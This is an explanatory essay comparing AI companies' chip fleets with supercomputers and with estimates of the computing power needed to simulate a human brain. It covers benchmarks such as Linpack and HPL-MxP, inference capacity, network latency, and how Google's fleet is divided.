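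This works because the improvement steps take little computation. For a million equations, the main calculation takes about 6.7 × 10^17 operations, while each improvement step takes roughly 4 × 10^12. Even a hundred steps would add less than 0.1%. The score is Linpack's standard number of operations divided by the time taken, so it can be far above the machine's 64-bit peak.

The two leading supercomputers, LineShine and El Capitan, rank in the opposite order on this test. El Capitan scored 16.7 exaFLOP/s, 9.2 times its Linpack speed. LineShine scored 7.92 exaFLOP/s, 3.6 times its Linpack speed, and came fourth. TOP500 considers LineShine's modest gain consistent with a machine that has only CPUs.

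El Capitan's score also allows a fairer comparison of sustained speeds. The score is 38% of the machine's 16-bit peak, which Prickett Morgan gives as 43.68 exaFLOP/s. An Ironwood pod has a 16-bit peak of 21.26 exaFLOP/s, so it would need to sustain 79% of its peak to match that score.

For Google's whole fleet, comparing sustained speeds gives almost the same ratio as comparing 8-bit peaks. Google's main chips are half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so 5 million H100e have a 16-bit peak of about 5 zettaFLOP/s. If Google's programs reach an assumed 40% of this peak, the fleet sustains 2 zettaFLOP/s. That is 119 times El Capitan's HPL-MxP score and 250 times LineShine's. The comparison is still imperfect because Google's machines would be running thousands of separate programs, while each supercomputer solved one system of equations.

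### Why one H100-equivalent can be worth more than another

Comparing AI fleets with each other avoids most of the problems with 64-bit numbers, but not those with memory. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory.

A model with 50 billion 8-bit weights takes up 50 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so it can read all the weights 67 times a second. Each pass takes about 100 billion operations, so serving one user requires only 6.7 teraFLOP/s, or 0.3% of the chip's 8-bit peak. Serving many users in the same pass uses more of the chip's computing capacity, but each user's conversation also takes up memory, and everyone waits longer.

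*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that estimates how much work a chip can do when running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that, by this index, Nvidia's GB300 can do about 25 times as much of this work as an H100, although it is only 2.5 times as fast on 8-bit numbers.

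A fleet of a million H100s and a fleet of 400,000 GB300s both count as a million H100e, but by Li's index the GB300s could do ten times as much agent work. Google's lead over Microsoft is therefore less certain for running AI agents than for training models.

The way the chips are connected also affects the estimate. The GB300 and B300 use the same silicon, but Nvidia links GB300s in groups of 72 and B300s usually in groups of eight. According to Nexithon Technologies, the larger group gives each chip about 1.9 times the modelled capacity. An estimator who knows which silicon a company bought, but not the type of rack, could therefore be wrong by almost a factor of two.

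Li's growth figures are based on the same index. In a year, capacity for agent work grew by a factor of 4.6 and 8-bit computing power by a factor of 2.6. If the older chips' capacity didn't change, the new chips added 3.6 units of capacity for every 1.6 units of computing power. Each new H100e therefore provided 2.25 times as much capacity for agent work as the average one already in use. This is far below the tenfold difference between the GB300 and the H100, presumably because both the old stock and the new purchases included many other chips.

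An inference index can't give a fleet one definite capacity either, because the result depends on the requests users send. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the same stock of chips at the end of 2025, running a model like Kimi K2.6, could have produced anywhere from 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second, depending on the length of the requests.

Speed for each user also trades off against total output. Nexithon Technologies describes November 2026 AI benchmark results from the industry group MLCommons for systems built with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each user, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second in total, but each user got 161, and nine in ten requests got their first token within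 0.2 seconds.

Software and storage can raise a fleet's output without new accelerators. The companies WEKA and Nebius ran 512 simultaneous coding sessions on a server with eight B300s. The server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour when it kept the earlier parts of each session in shared storage as when it relied on the chips' own memory and had to recalculate much of that material.

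## Whether a dispersed fleet can work as one machine

The comparisons with El Capitan add up chips that may be thousands of kilometres apart. In May 2008 Simon Waters, a CircleID reader who had trained on Cray supercomputers, objected to Turner's estimate for Google on these grounds. One system he had worked on simulated fluids by giving each processor a piece of the fluid. At every time step, processors with neighbouring pieces exchanged data, and the machine added up totals across all the processors. Its speed therefore depended on the network, memory and storage as well as the processors.

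Google's data centres were spread around the world, so Waters guessed that messages between them took many orders of magnitude longer than messages inside a supercomputer. This delay hardly matters for a search query, which can take 50 milliseconds to reach the right place. He compared the fleet to London's commuter trains, which together have more horsepower than any aircraft carrier but are unsuited to fighting a war.

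Turner agreed that supercomputers are tuned to particular problems, but thought distance was a smaller obstacle because a single Google data centre held thousands or tens of thousands of machines, enough for most computations. The TOP500 requires all of a system's machines to be in one data centre, a rule he considered dated. He wrote that Google would fill more than 20 places on the list even under that rule.

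This was plausible. The IBM cluster that used the same kind of network as Google had the equivalent of 578 eight-core servers and made the list with 21 teraFLOP/s. By the lowest server count from that month, Google had 6,000 servers at each of 36 sites. If all of them were as slow as the dual-core AMD machine, each site would have had a peak of 132 teraFLOP/s and needed only 16% of that to match the IBM cluster.

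### Delays within a building and between cities

Latency is the time a message takes to arrive, and bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second. A company can increase bandwidth by laying more cable, but it can't reduce latency below the time light takes to make the journey. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second.

For Google's 2026 equipment, bandwidth between sites is a hundredth to a thousandth of bandwidth within a site, according to AlgeriaTech. Its article *What Google Actually Announced at Next ’26* gives 19.2 terabits per second for the links inside a pod of TPU 8i chips. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives 47 petabits per second for a network of 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or roughly 0.35 terabits per second per chip.

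| Connection | Example distance | Shortest possible round trip | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a rack or pod | 2 metres | 0.02 microseconds | 19,200 gigabits/s |
| Across a building | 200 metres | 2 microseconds | About 350 gigabits/s |
| Between cities | 1,000 kilometres | 10,000 microseconds | 0.35–3.5 gigabits/s |

Real messages take longer because switches and software add delays. AlgeriaTech says latency is 10 to 100 times higher between sites than within a site, a much smaller gap than in the table. That ratio would fit data centres a few tens of kilometres apart, with switches causing most of the delay inside each building.

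An H100 could perform 20 trillion 8-bit operations in the 10 milliseconds a signal takes to make a round trip between cities. How much of that time it can use depends on the program. In a made-up example, a fluid simulation needs 1 millisecond of arithmetic per time step, followed by a global sum. If the sum takes 0.02 milliseconds inside one building, the processors are busy 98% of the time. If it takes 10 milliseconds between two cities, they are busy 9% of the time. Using ten times as many processors would cut the arithmetic to 0.1 milliseconds, but would shorten each step only from 11 milliseconds to 10.1.

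The layout of the network matters even inside a pod. Google connects its TPU 8t training chips in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so each chip has direct links only to its neighbours. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that a message in a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips may need 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The grid is efficient when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, as in Waters's fluid simulation. It is less suitable for AI models that send each piece of text to whichever chip holds the relevant part of the model. For the TPU 8i, Google therefore chose a layout with at most seven hops, which it says reduces latency by up to half for programs in which chips exchange a lot of data.

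### Work that splits into independent pieces

Some problems need almost no communication between computers. BOINC lets volunteers lend their home computers to research projects such as SETI@home, which searches radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. Each computer downloads a piece of a recording, analyses it alone and sends back the result. If a volunteer switches off the computer, the project can give the same piece to someone else. Folding@home similarly gives volunteers separate simulations of how proteins move.

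Turner reported that BOINC projects, which run on home computers, were averaging 1.1 petaFLOP/s in May 2008, slightly more than the speed expected of Roadrunner. Adding up the speeds of distant machines is reasonable for the work these projects do, but the same computers would have been almost useless for Waters's fluid simulation.

Most of a technology company's work is closer to BOINC's. One person's search doesn't depend on another's, and a chatbot can answer different users from different data centres. A request to a large AI model may need dozens of closely connected chips, but not the whole fleet. So the fleet's total speed is a fair guide to how many such requests it can handle, apart from memory limits, which H100e doesn't measure.

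Supercomputer specialists call this "capacity" and distinguish it from "capability", which is the power to solve one very large problem quickly. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the TOP500's organisers believe growth has shifted from capability systems to capacity systems, as AI clusters take more of the new hardware. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) also links the record low number of new machines on the November list to demand from AI data centres.

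### Parts of fleets that have run as one machine

Microsoft's Eagle is the best direct evidence that part of a commercial fleet can work as a supercomputer. TOP500's *Microsoft Azure* lists it as an NDv5 system connected by InfiniBand, and NDv5 is a type of server that Microsoft rents to cloud customers. Eagle reached 561 petaFLOP/s on Linpack, 66% of its peak, which is slightly better than El Capitan's 64%. Cloud servers can evidently work together well on a tightly coupled problem if they are in one place and have a fast enough network.

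Eagle entered the list in third place in November 2023 and has since fallen to seventh with the same score. Microsoft could probably list a larger part of its fleet, but it has not. If it bought 21% of the 4 million Hoppers that Jensen Huang counted, it has 840,000, enough for 58 machines of Eagle's size. The sixth-place machine has a score of 571.5 petaFLOP/s, according to TOP500 (2026), so Microsoft could take places 7 to 64 with them.

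Those 58 scores would add up to about 33 exaFLOP/s, more than the 19.57 exaFLOP/s 翁 gives for all 500 systems on the November list. Turner's claim of more than 20 places would be modest for a hyperscaler today, if its chips are in large enough groups with suitable networks. But the 33 exaFLOP/s would be the sum of 58 separate tests, and no single program would run at that speed.

The TOP500 relies on voluntary submissions, so *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compiled its own dataset of 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025. It counts a system only if its chips are on one contiguous campus, can support the training of large AI models, and have at least 1% of the speed of the leading system at the time. The leader in 2019 was Summit, an American government supercomputer with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's speed.

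But Colossus was much smaller than a hyperscaler's fleet. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024, almost seven times what Colossus had a few months later. The dataset doesn't show how large Google's biggest system was, because Google publishes little about where it installs its TPUs.

The dataset also gives the advertised peak speed of all the chips on a campus, whether or not a single program ever used them all. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. Epoch AI doesn't know whether Meta ever used the whole cluster for one run. A campus's total is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the size of a single job.

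### Training one model in several data centres

Electricity is the main reason to spread a training run over several sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system would need 9 gigawatts in 2030 if growth continued. That is as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. The paper suggests that companies may divide training among several sites instead.

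Training a model can be spread across distant sites more easily than a fluid simulation can. Each site has a complete copy of the model, split among many chips that exchange data constantly, and works through different examples from the other sites. The sites only have to send each other their proposed changes to the model's weights, once per training step.

For a model with a trillion weights, sending a 16-bit change for each weight means sending 16 terabits per step. This would take between 0.03 and 0.34 seconds if the connection between sites had a hundredth to a thousandth of the 47 petabits per second available inside one of Google's networks. If each step also needed 2 seconds of arithmetic, the chips would be idle for 2 to 15% of the time. The extra 10 milliseconds of latency would barely matter. Exchanging changes less often would reduce the idle time, but the copies of the model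 would diverge between exchanges.

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on TPUs in several data centres and kept the copies of the model synchronised, according to its 2023 technical report. The report does not give the number of chips. The example shows that a company can train one model across sites, but not how much of its fleet can take part before the losses become too large.

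Google's more recent claims are much more ambitious. In 2026, Google Cloud announced that it could connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data centre, or more than a million across several sites, into a single training cluster. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google promises "near-linear scaling" up to a million chips, meaning that twice as many chips would do almost twice as much work.

In September, Google described the plan again at SEMICON Taiwan, a chip-industry trade show. The speaker was Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *Google's Taipei Expansion* (2026). Lin (2026), in *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips*, reports that the talk covered links between clusters, between data centres and eventually across several data centres, as well as the limits set by electricity.

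None of these accounts reports a completed training run on a million chips, or even on 134,000. Google gives a speed of more than 1,700 exaFLOP/s for the smaller network, but this is just the number of chips times their peak speed. Each TPU 8t peaks at 12.6 petaFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers, so 134,000 of them come to about 1,690 exaFLOP/s. The figure makes no allowance for communication, so it doesn't measure how well the network scales.

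A million TPU 8t chips probably didn't exist at the time either. Broadcom shipped only about 800,000 TPUs of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, and MediaTek's shipments seem to have been behind Broadcom's. Google could include older TPUs, but it made the million-chip claim specifically for the 8t.

Such a cluster would be very large even by Google's standards. The TPU 8t is twice as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so each chip provides about 3.2 H100e. The network of 134,000 chips would have about 430,000 H100e, and a million chips would have 3.2 million H100e, almost as much as Google had running in all its data centres at the end of 2025. If each 8t needs about as much power as a v7, a million would draw roughly 1.7 gigawatts, which would be hard to supply at one site.

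Failures are another obstacle. In a tightly coupled job, one broken chip can stop all the others. If each chip failed once every five years on average (an invented rate), a job on 9,600 chips would have a failure every four and a half hours, and a job on a million chips would have one every 2.6 minutes. Google says it designed the TPU 8t with a target of spending more than 97% of its time on useful work. To meet that target on a million chips, the system would have to recover from each failure in less than five seconds.

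The number of chips that can work on one problem has grown, and AI training is no longer strictly limited to the chips in one building. But Google has not shown that a million chips can train one model efficiently, and its method would not help a program that needs totals across all its chips every millisecond.

### From chips sold to chips running

A company cannot put all the chips it owns on one project, however good its network, because many are not yet running. Of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on the installation delay.

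There is little evidence on the real delay. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year it reduced this to weeks. But these figures count from when the hardware reaches CoreWeave, so they leave out server assembly. Problems with a new hardware model can add months. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations in early 2025, even after customers had received the servers.

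Using one typical delay for every chip can also give the wrong total. Epoch AI gives an example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost immediately. If total purchases grew from 1 million to 3 million in that year, a uniform one-year delay would put the working fleet at 1 million. The actual number running would be about 1.67 million, which is a third of the 3 million plus two-thirds of the original 1 million.

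For Google, Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. Its median estimate is that 3.42 million of the company's 4.98 million H100e (69%) were running at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 2.6 to 4.6 million.

### How Google divides its fleet

Google told investors that about half of its machine-learning computing power went to its cloud business in 2025, and that the share would be just over half in 2026. It did not say whether it measured computing power by speed, electricity or money.

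The cloud half is not all rented to outsiders, because it includes Gemini, Google's AI model, when businesses use it. The internal half includes DeepMind's research and Gemini's consumer products, but also advertising, recommendations and Google's other services. Epoch AI therefore estimates DeepMind's share of each half:

*DeepMind's share = 50% × 35% + 50% × 57% = 46%*

Multiplying 46% by 3.42 million gives about 1.58 million H100e, the estimate for DeepMind given at the beginning. The same median values divide the whole fleet as follows:

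| Use at the end of 2025 | H100e | Share of owned fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet running | 1.56 million | 31% |
| Cloud customers' rentals and other companies' models | 1.11 million | 22% |
| Advertising, recommendations and other internal work | 0.74 million | 15% |
| Gemini for businesses | 0.60 million | 12% |
| DeepMind research and Gemini for consumers | 0.97 million | 20% |

The 35% and 57% are educated guesses, with intervals of 20 to 61% and 40 to 81%. Epoch AI doubts that Gemini for businesses used more than 1 million H100e, because Anthropic had more business customers and probably needed less than that to serve all its users. The 57% is based partly on Google's reported spending of $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that is mainly shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, including the use of about 0.9 million H100e. If Google got a similar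 amount of computing power for its research spending, DeepMind's research alone used around 1 million H100e.

SemiAnalysis puts DeepMind's share higher, with about 40% of Google's computing power going to training alone. This is hard to reconcile with what Google told investors, because training belongs to the internal half, and only 10% of the total would be left for search, advertising, YouTube and Gemini's consumer products. Meta, whose advertising revenue is similar to Google's, probably uses about half of its working AI chips for recommendations and other core business. The best guess in Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter was also that DeepMind used slightly less than half of Google's total. That seems reasonable, though a third or two-thirds would fit the evidence too.

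Google could move some of this computing power to DeepMind, but not freely, because it has contracts to supply capacity to cloud customers and advertising pays for much of the fleet. Older chips may also be in the wrong buildings or have networks too slow for a large training run.

### What one project can use

DeepMind's 1.58 million H100e have to serve users and run many experiments at once. If DeepMind divides its computing power as OpenAI appears to have done in 2025, less than a quarter, or under 0.4 million H100e, goes to the final training runs of its models. That is about the computing power of the 134,000-chip network that Google announced.

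Each deduction lowers the ratio to El Capitan, which has about 44,100 H100e at peak 8-bit speed:

| Google's computing power at the end of 2025 | H100e | Ratio to El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| All chips owned | 4.98 million | 113 |
| Chips running | 3.42 million | 78 |
| DeepMind's share | 1.58 million | 36 |
| Final training runs | Under 0.4 million | Under 9 |

El Capitan has run Linpack as one machine, so its full size is a fair measure of the largest job it can do, even though its operators presumably also divide it among several projects most of the time. The last row of the table is the closest equivalent for Google, and even that figure is too high if DeepMind was training more than one model.

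These figures do not account for utilisation. Epoch AI counts the chips available to a developer and doesn't estimate how often they are idle or how close their programs come to peak speed. Google's 97% target covers only the share of time spent on useful work. If programs reach an assumed 40% of peak speed during that time, the overall rate is 0.97 × 0.40, or about 39%. At that rate, 0.4 million H100e would sustain about 3% of the peak speed of all the chips Google owns. The ratios to El Capitan would change much less, because El Capitan's programs also run below peak.

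A company can also use chips it doesn't own. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month. Epoch AI presumes that these are Blackwells, equivalent to around 280,000 H100s, or about 18% of the computing power DeepMind had at the end of 2025. They would not appear in a count of Google's fleet.

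## Comparing a fleet with the computing power needed to simulate a brain

Forecasters have also compared computers with the human brain to predict when machines could do what people do. In the best-known forecasts of this kind, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each estimated the brain's computing power and extrapolated the growth of computer hardware to find the year when it would match the brain. The inference is that once the hardware is powerful enough, only the software is missing. Applied to a fleet, this inference would mean that a company might already own enough hardware for human-level AI, or for millions of copies of it.

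Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that the software could take longer than the hardware. Moravec argued that computing power was the "pacing factor" for AI, as Carlsmith reports in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). According to the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers, Kurzweil expected brain-like hardware by about 2020 but human-level AI only by about 2030, because programmers would need fast computers before they could develop the software.

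### How much computing power a brain needs

Published estimates of the computing power required range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. The range is so wide partly because some estimates are for simulating a brain, which means reproducing the activity of its cells, while others are for matching its abilities by any method. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* notes that large language models may reach human-scale intelligence by imitating people, without being digital brains.

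Simulating a physical system can take far more computing power than matching the useful computation it does. In an example from a reader of the AI Impacts page, a few thousand molecules do no more useful computation than a Z80, a simple processor from the 1970s. Simulating the molecules in real time takes a very powerful computer, but almost any computer can imitate a Z80.

The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that send electrical pulses called spikes to one another through junctions called synapses. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute calculated what a real-time simulation would need at different levels of detail:

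*number of parts × operations per part × time steps per second = FLOP/s*

| Level of detail | Parts | Operations per part | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory, terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^13 | 1 | 100 | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^15 | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Metabolism | 10^18 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 | 1 million |

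A spiking model treats each neuron as a unit that adds up incoming spikes and sometimes sends its own. An electrophysiological model divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments and calculates the electrical state of each one. A metabolic model also tracks the chemicals inside the neuron. Participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered these three levels of detail the most plausible. The most detailed of them needs ten million times as much computing power as the least detailed.

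Sandberg and Bostrom give 10^18 for spiking neurons, and later writers have repeated that figure, but the inputs multiply to 10^19. The lower figure would be right for 10^14 synapses, which is closer to recent counts.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* projected, on an optimistic trend, that a $1 million supercomputer would reach 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019. Carlsmith estimated that Fugaku, a supercomputer from 2020, performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and cost roughly $1 billion.

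Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. He wrote for a grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. In his main method, he estimates that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses each second and allows 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. This is lower than Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons, mainly because their calculation updates every connection 1,000 times a second, while a typical synapse may carry a spike only about once a second.

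Carlsmith also considered an upper limit based on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain that uses 12 watts, the figure given in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), could therefore erase at most 4 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation in an equivalent program corresponds to at least one erased bit, the program needs no more than 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this kind of argument conclusive. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the brain's tasks, and gave less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10^21.

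The older estimates fall within Carlsmith's main range. Moravec compared the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that begins to process an image, with computer-vision programs and put its work at about 1 billion instructions per second. He multiplied this by 100,000 to get 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this method less than his own, partly because the rest of the brain may work differently from the retina. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

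AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measured communication instead. Nobody knows how many operations the brain performs, but spikes carry most of its long-distance messages and are easier to count. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second to estimate that the brain sends 18 to 640 trillion signals per second. The closest computer benchmark measures traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links in a huge random network that a machine can follow each second. The record in November 2014 was 23 trillion, held by Sequoia, the IBM supercomputer that Alertra had compared with Google's fleet.

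By this measure, the best supercomputer was already within the brain's range. AI Impacts also converted the brain's score using the typical ratio between the two measures on supercomputers, and got 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. It has not investigated whether the ratio is similar for the brain.

### How many brains a fleet equals

Turner's 2008 estimate for Google was 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and the fleet's peak 8-bit speed at the end of 2025 was about 10^22. The table shows both figures divided by the main requirements for simulating a brain.

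| Requirement | FLOP/s per brain | Brains, 2008 fleet | Brains, 2025 fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching abilities, low end | 10^13 | 5,000 | 1 billion |
| Moravec's scaled-up retina | 10^14 | 500 | 100 million |
| Matching abilities, probably enough | 10^15 | 50 | 10 million |
| Kurzweil's count of connections | 2 × 10^16 | 2.5 | 500,000 |
| Matching abilities, high end | 10^17 | 0.5 | 100,000 |
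| Simulating spiking neurons | 10^18 | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| Simulating electrophysiology | 10^22 | 0.000005 | 1 |
| Simulating metabolism | 10^25 | 0.000000005 | 0.001 |

Google's 2025 fleet has enough computing power to simulate ten million brains if each requires 10^15 FLOP/s, but only one if a brain requires 10^22. The number of brains therefore depends far more on the assumed requirement than on any remaining uncertainty about the fleet. Counting only the chips that were running, for example, would reduce the ten million to 6.8 million. Even the two fleets differ by a factor of only 200,000, compared with a factor of a trillion between the lowest and highest requirements in the table.

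*What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016) did the same calculation for all the world's computers. Katja Grace of AI Impacts put their total speed at 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The median of the published brain estimates she used was 10^18 FLOP/s, so the world's hardware equalled between 200 and 1,500 brains. With the lowest estimate, 3 × 10^13, it could have equalled 50 million. She called the results "very sketchy and probably inaccurate" but preferred them to having no projection. At her median, Google's fleet alone equalled 10,000 brains nine years later, though this figure uses the fleet's 8-bit speed, while the older totals used other measures.

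### What brain simulations need besides speed

These brain counts assume that every chip runs at peak speed and has all the data it needs. Carlsmith explicitly makes a similar assumption, that there is enough memory and communication, and warns that his estimates therefore can't show which actual computers could match a brain. Large brain simulations give some idea of how much memory and communication limits matter.

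Researchers could simulate a network the size of a brain long before they could run one at a useful speed. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2005 simulation by Eugene Izhikevich with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, which ran on only 27 processors and took 50 days to run one second of brain activity. Izhikevich didn't have enough memory to store the connections, so his program regenerated them whenever it needed them.

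Supercomputers made larger models practical. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (2019) describes a run on Japan's K computer with 6.04 billion neurons, more than a third of the number in the human cortex. It predicts that exascale machines could simulate a whole brain. *CORTEX* (2024) mentions a human-scale model of the cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain, with 68 billion neurons.

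A team at Fudan University in Shanghai then built a model of the whole brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports a run with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. It ran 65 times slower than a real brain when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 times slower when they fired 30 times a second. Even if speed had increased in proportion to the number of GPUs, running in real time would have taken 0.9 to 1.7 million of them. By contrast, if a brain required 10^18 FLOP/s, about 500 H100s would be enough to simulate it. An H100 may be faster than the GPUs Fudan used, but not by the factor of thousands needed to explain this difference.

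*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as the earlier model. It ran on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, each with two processors, and sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s. That is only 1.1% of those nodes' combined 64-bit peak of about 2,220 petaFLOP/s, compared with 80% on Linpack. Delivering spikes means fetching scattered data from memory and doing very little arithmetic on it. LineShine's HPCG score is similarly low, at 22 petaFLOP/s, probably for much the same reason.

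Holding the LineShine model in memory took at least 4,608 nodes with 576 gigabytes each, or about 2,650 terabytes in total. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of its own memory. If all of Google's accelerators had that much per H100e, 5 million H100e would hold 400,000 terabytes, enough for about 150 copies of the LineShine model or 50 brains at Sandberg and Bostrom's 8,000 terabytes each. The same fleet had enough arithmetic speed for 10,000 brains. The servers around the accelerators have additional memory, but the accelerators would read it more slowly.

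Software can reduce the memory needed. In a smaller test, Feng and colleagues cut memory use to about 22% of the original by compressing the index of connections and regenerating synapses with random-number formulas instead of storing them. This works because the synapses in their model are drawn at random and never change, so it would not work for a copy of a particular person's brain, whose connections would have to be measured and stored. Memory is also less of a problem for an AI system that only has to match the brain's abilities, because many users can share one copy of its weights.

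In a brain simulation, each spike is a very small message with many destinations. In Feng and colleagues' simulation on LineShine, messages averaged 357 bytes, and each process sent them to an average of 19,000 others. Network links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so sending such small messages separately would use only about 4% of a link's bandwidth. Feng and colleagues therefore bundled the messages. Real spikes also take time to travel along nerve fibres. This delay averaged 76 time steps in the model, and the program used it to send messages while the processors did other work. The program ran 59% to 262% faster than with standard communication software.

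If simulating a single brain took 10^22 FLOP/s, all of Google's chips would have to work on it together, and the distance between them would matter a great deal. At 10,000 time steps per second, a signal in optical fibre travels only 20 kilometres per step, although some messages could take longer because signals in the brain are also delayed. Distance would matter little if the fleet ran 10,000 separate brains, since each could stay in one building.

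Google's 10^22 FLOP/s is its speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and a brain simulation may need more bits per number. The Fudan platform used a mixture of formats, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). The team found that errors grew over longer simulations, but considered them acceptable over the 0.8 seconds between brain scans. If a simulation needed 64-bit arithmetic throughout, Google's estimated 64-bit speed of 24 to 39 exaFLOP/s would be enough to run 24 to 39 spiking brain simulations instead of 10,000. The 8-bit speed is more reasonable to use when the goal is to match the brain's abilities rather than simulate it, since AI models already use short formats.

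The LineShine model is also much simpler than a brain. Its neurons add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, and its synapses never change, so it can't learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because there isn't enough biological evidence to set the learning parameters across a whole brain. They also couldn't check the model in detail, because no existing method records individual spikes across a whole brain.

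### Checking a hardware total against its price

In March 2016, Grace (2016) discovered that the estimate she had been using of the world's computing hardware, which was based on Naik's 2014 notes, was far too high. Naik had started from Hilbert and López's estimates for 2007, when general-purpose computers performed 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second and made up 3% of all computing. That puts the world total at about 2 × 10^20. The other 97%, specialised hardware such as graphics chips, had been growing by more than 80% a year. Seven more years of such growth give about 1.5 × 10^22, near the bottom of Naik's range of 10^22 to 10^24.

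Grace tripled this range to bring it up to date and multiplied it by the price of computing power:

*3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s × $3 × 10^-9 per FLOP/s ≈ $10^14 to $10^16*

The world's total wealth was about $2.5 × 10^14, so computers would have made up between 40% and 4,000% of it. Grace first considered whether large projects paid unusually low prices for hardware, but her price data already included supercomputers. A comparison with the world's annual income gave nearly the same result, so the wealth figure wasn't the problem either.

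She then looked at actual spending on hardware, which was $300 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. At current prices, and allowing for how long computers last, this could have paid for a world total of only 7.5 × 10^19 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. She raised the bottom of the range to 2 × 10^20 because the total had probably not shrunk since 2007. The top of the new range was 2,000 times lower than the top of the old one. At the same price per FLOP/s, the hardware would be worth $0.6 to $4.5 trillion, or roughly 0.2% to 2% of global wealth.

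If the corrected total was right, the world's computing power had grown by 25% a year or less since 2007, far more slowly than before, and Grace couldn't explain the slowdown. Even so, the spending data seem more trustworthy than a growth rate extended for years beyond the last measurement.

The same check is useful for a company's fleet. At the chip prices used earlier, Google's TPUs at the end of 2025 cost about $25 billion and its Nvidia chips about $22 billion. The total of $47 billion is about half of Google's capital expenditure for 2025 alone, and Google bought the chips over several years, so it could afford 5 million H100e. The chips for a fleet of 100 million H100e would cost nearly $1 trillion, which would be impossible. The check could still miss an error of a factor of two.

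The price per FLOP/s must also be for the same number format as the total. El Capitan cost an estimated $600 million and has a 64-bit peak of 2.8 exaFLOP/s. Multiplying its price per FLOP/s by Google's 8-bit total would value the fleet at about $2.1 trillion, which is so high that an estimator might wrongly reject a good estimate.

### Whether only the software is missing

Dettmers objected in 2015 that Kurzweil's requirement left out much of what neurons do. For example, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs can produce their own spikes, which changes how the neuron responds. He also considered brain simulations weak evidence about future AI. Researchers can check whether a simulation's activity resembles a brain's, but this doesn't show that the simulation can do anything useful. The Fudan team reported a correlation of over 0.65 between its model and a real brain during visual tasks,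 but Dettmers would have wanted a simulated visual system to recognise the objects in a standard set of photographs.

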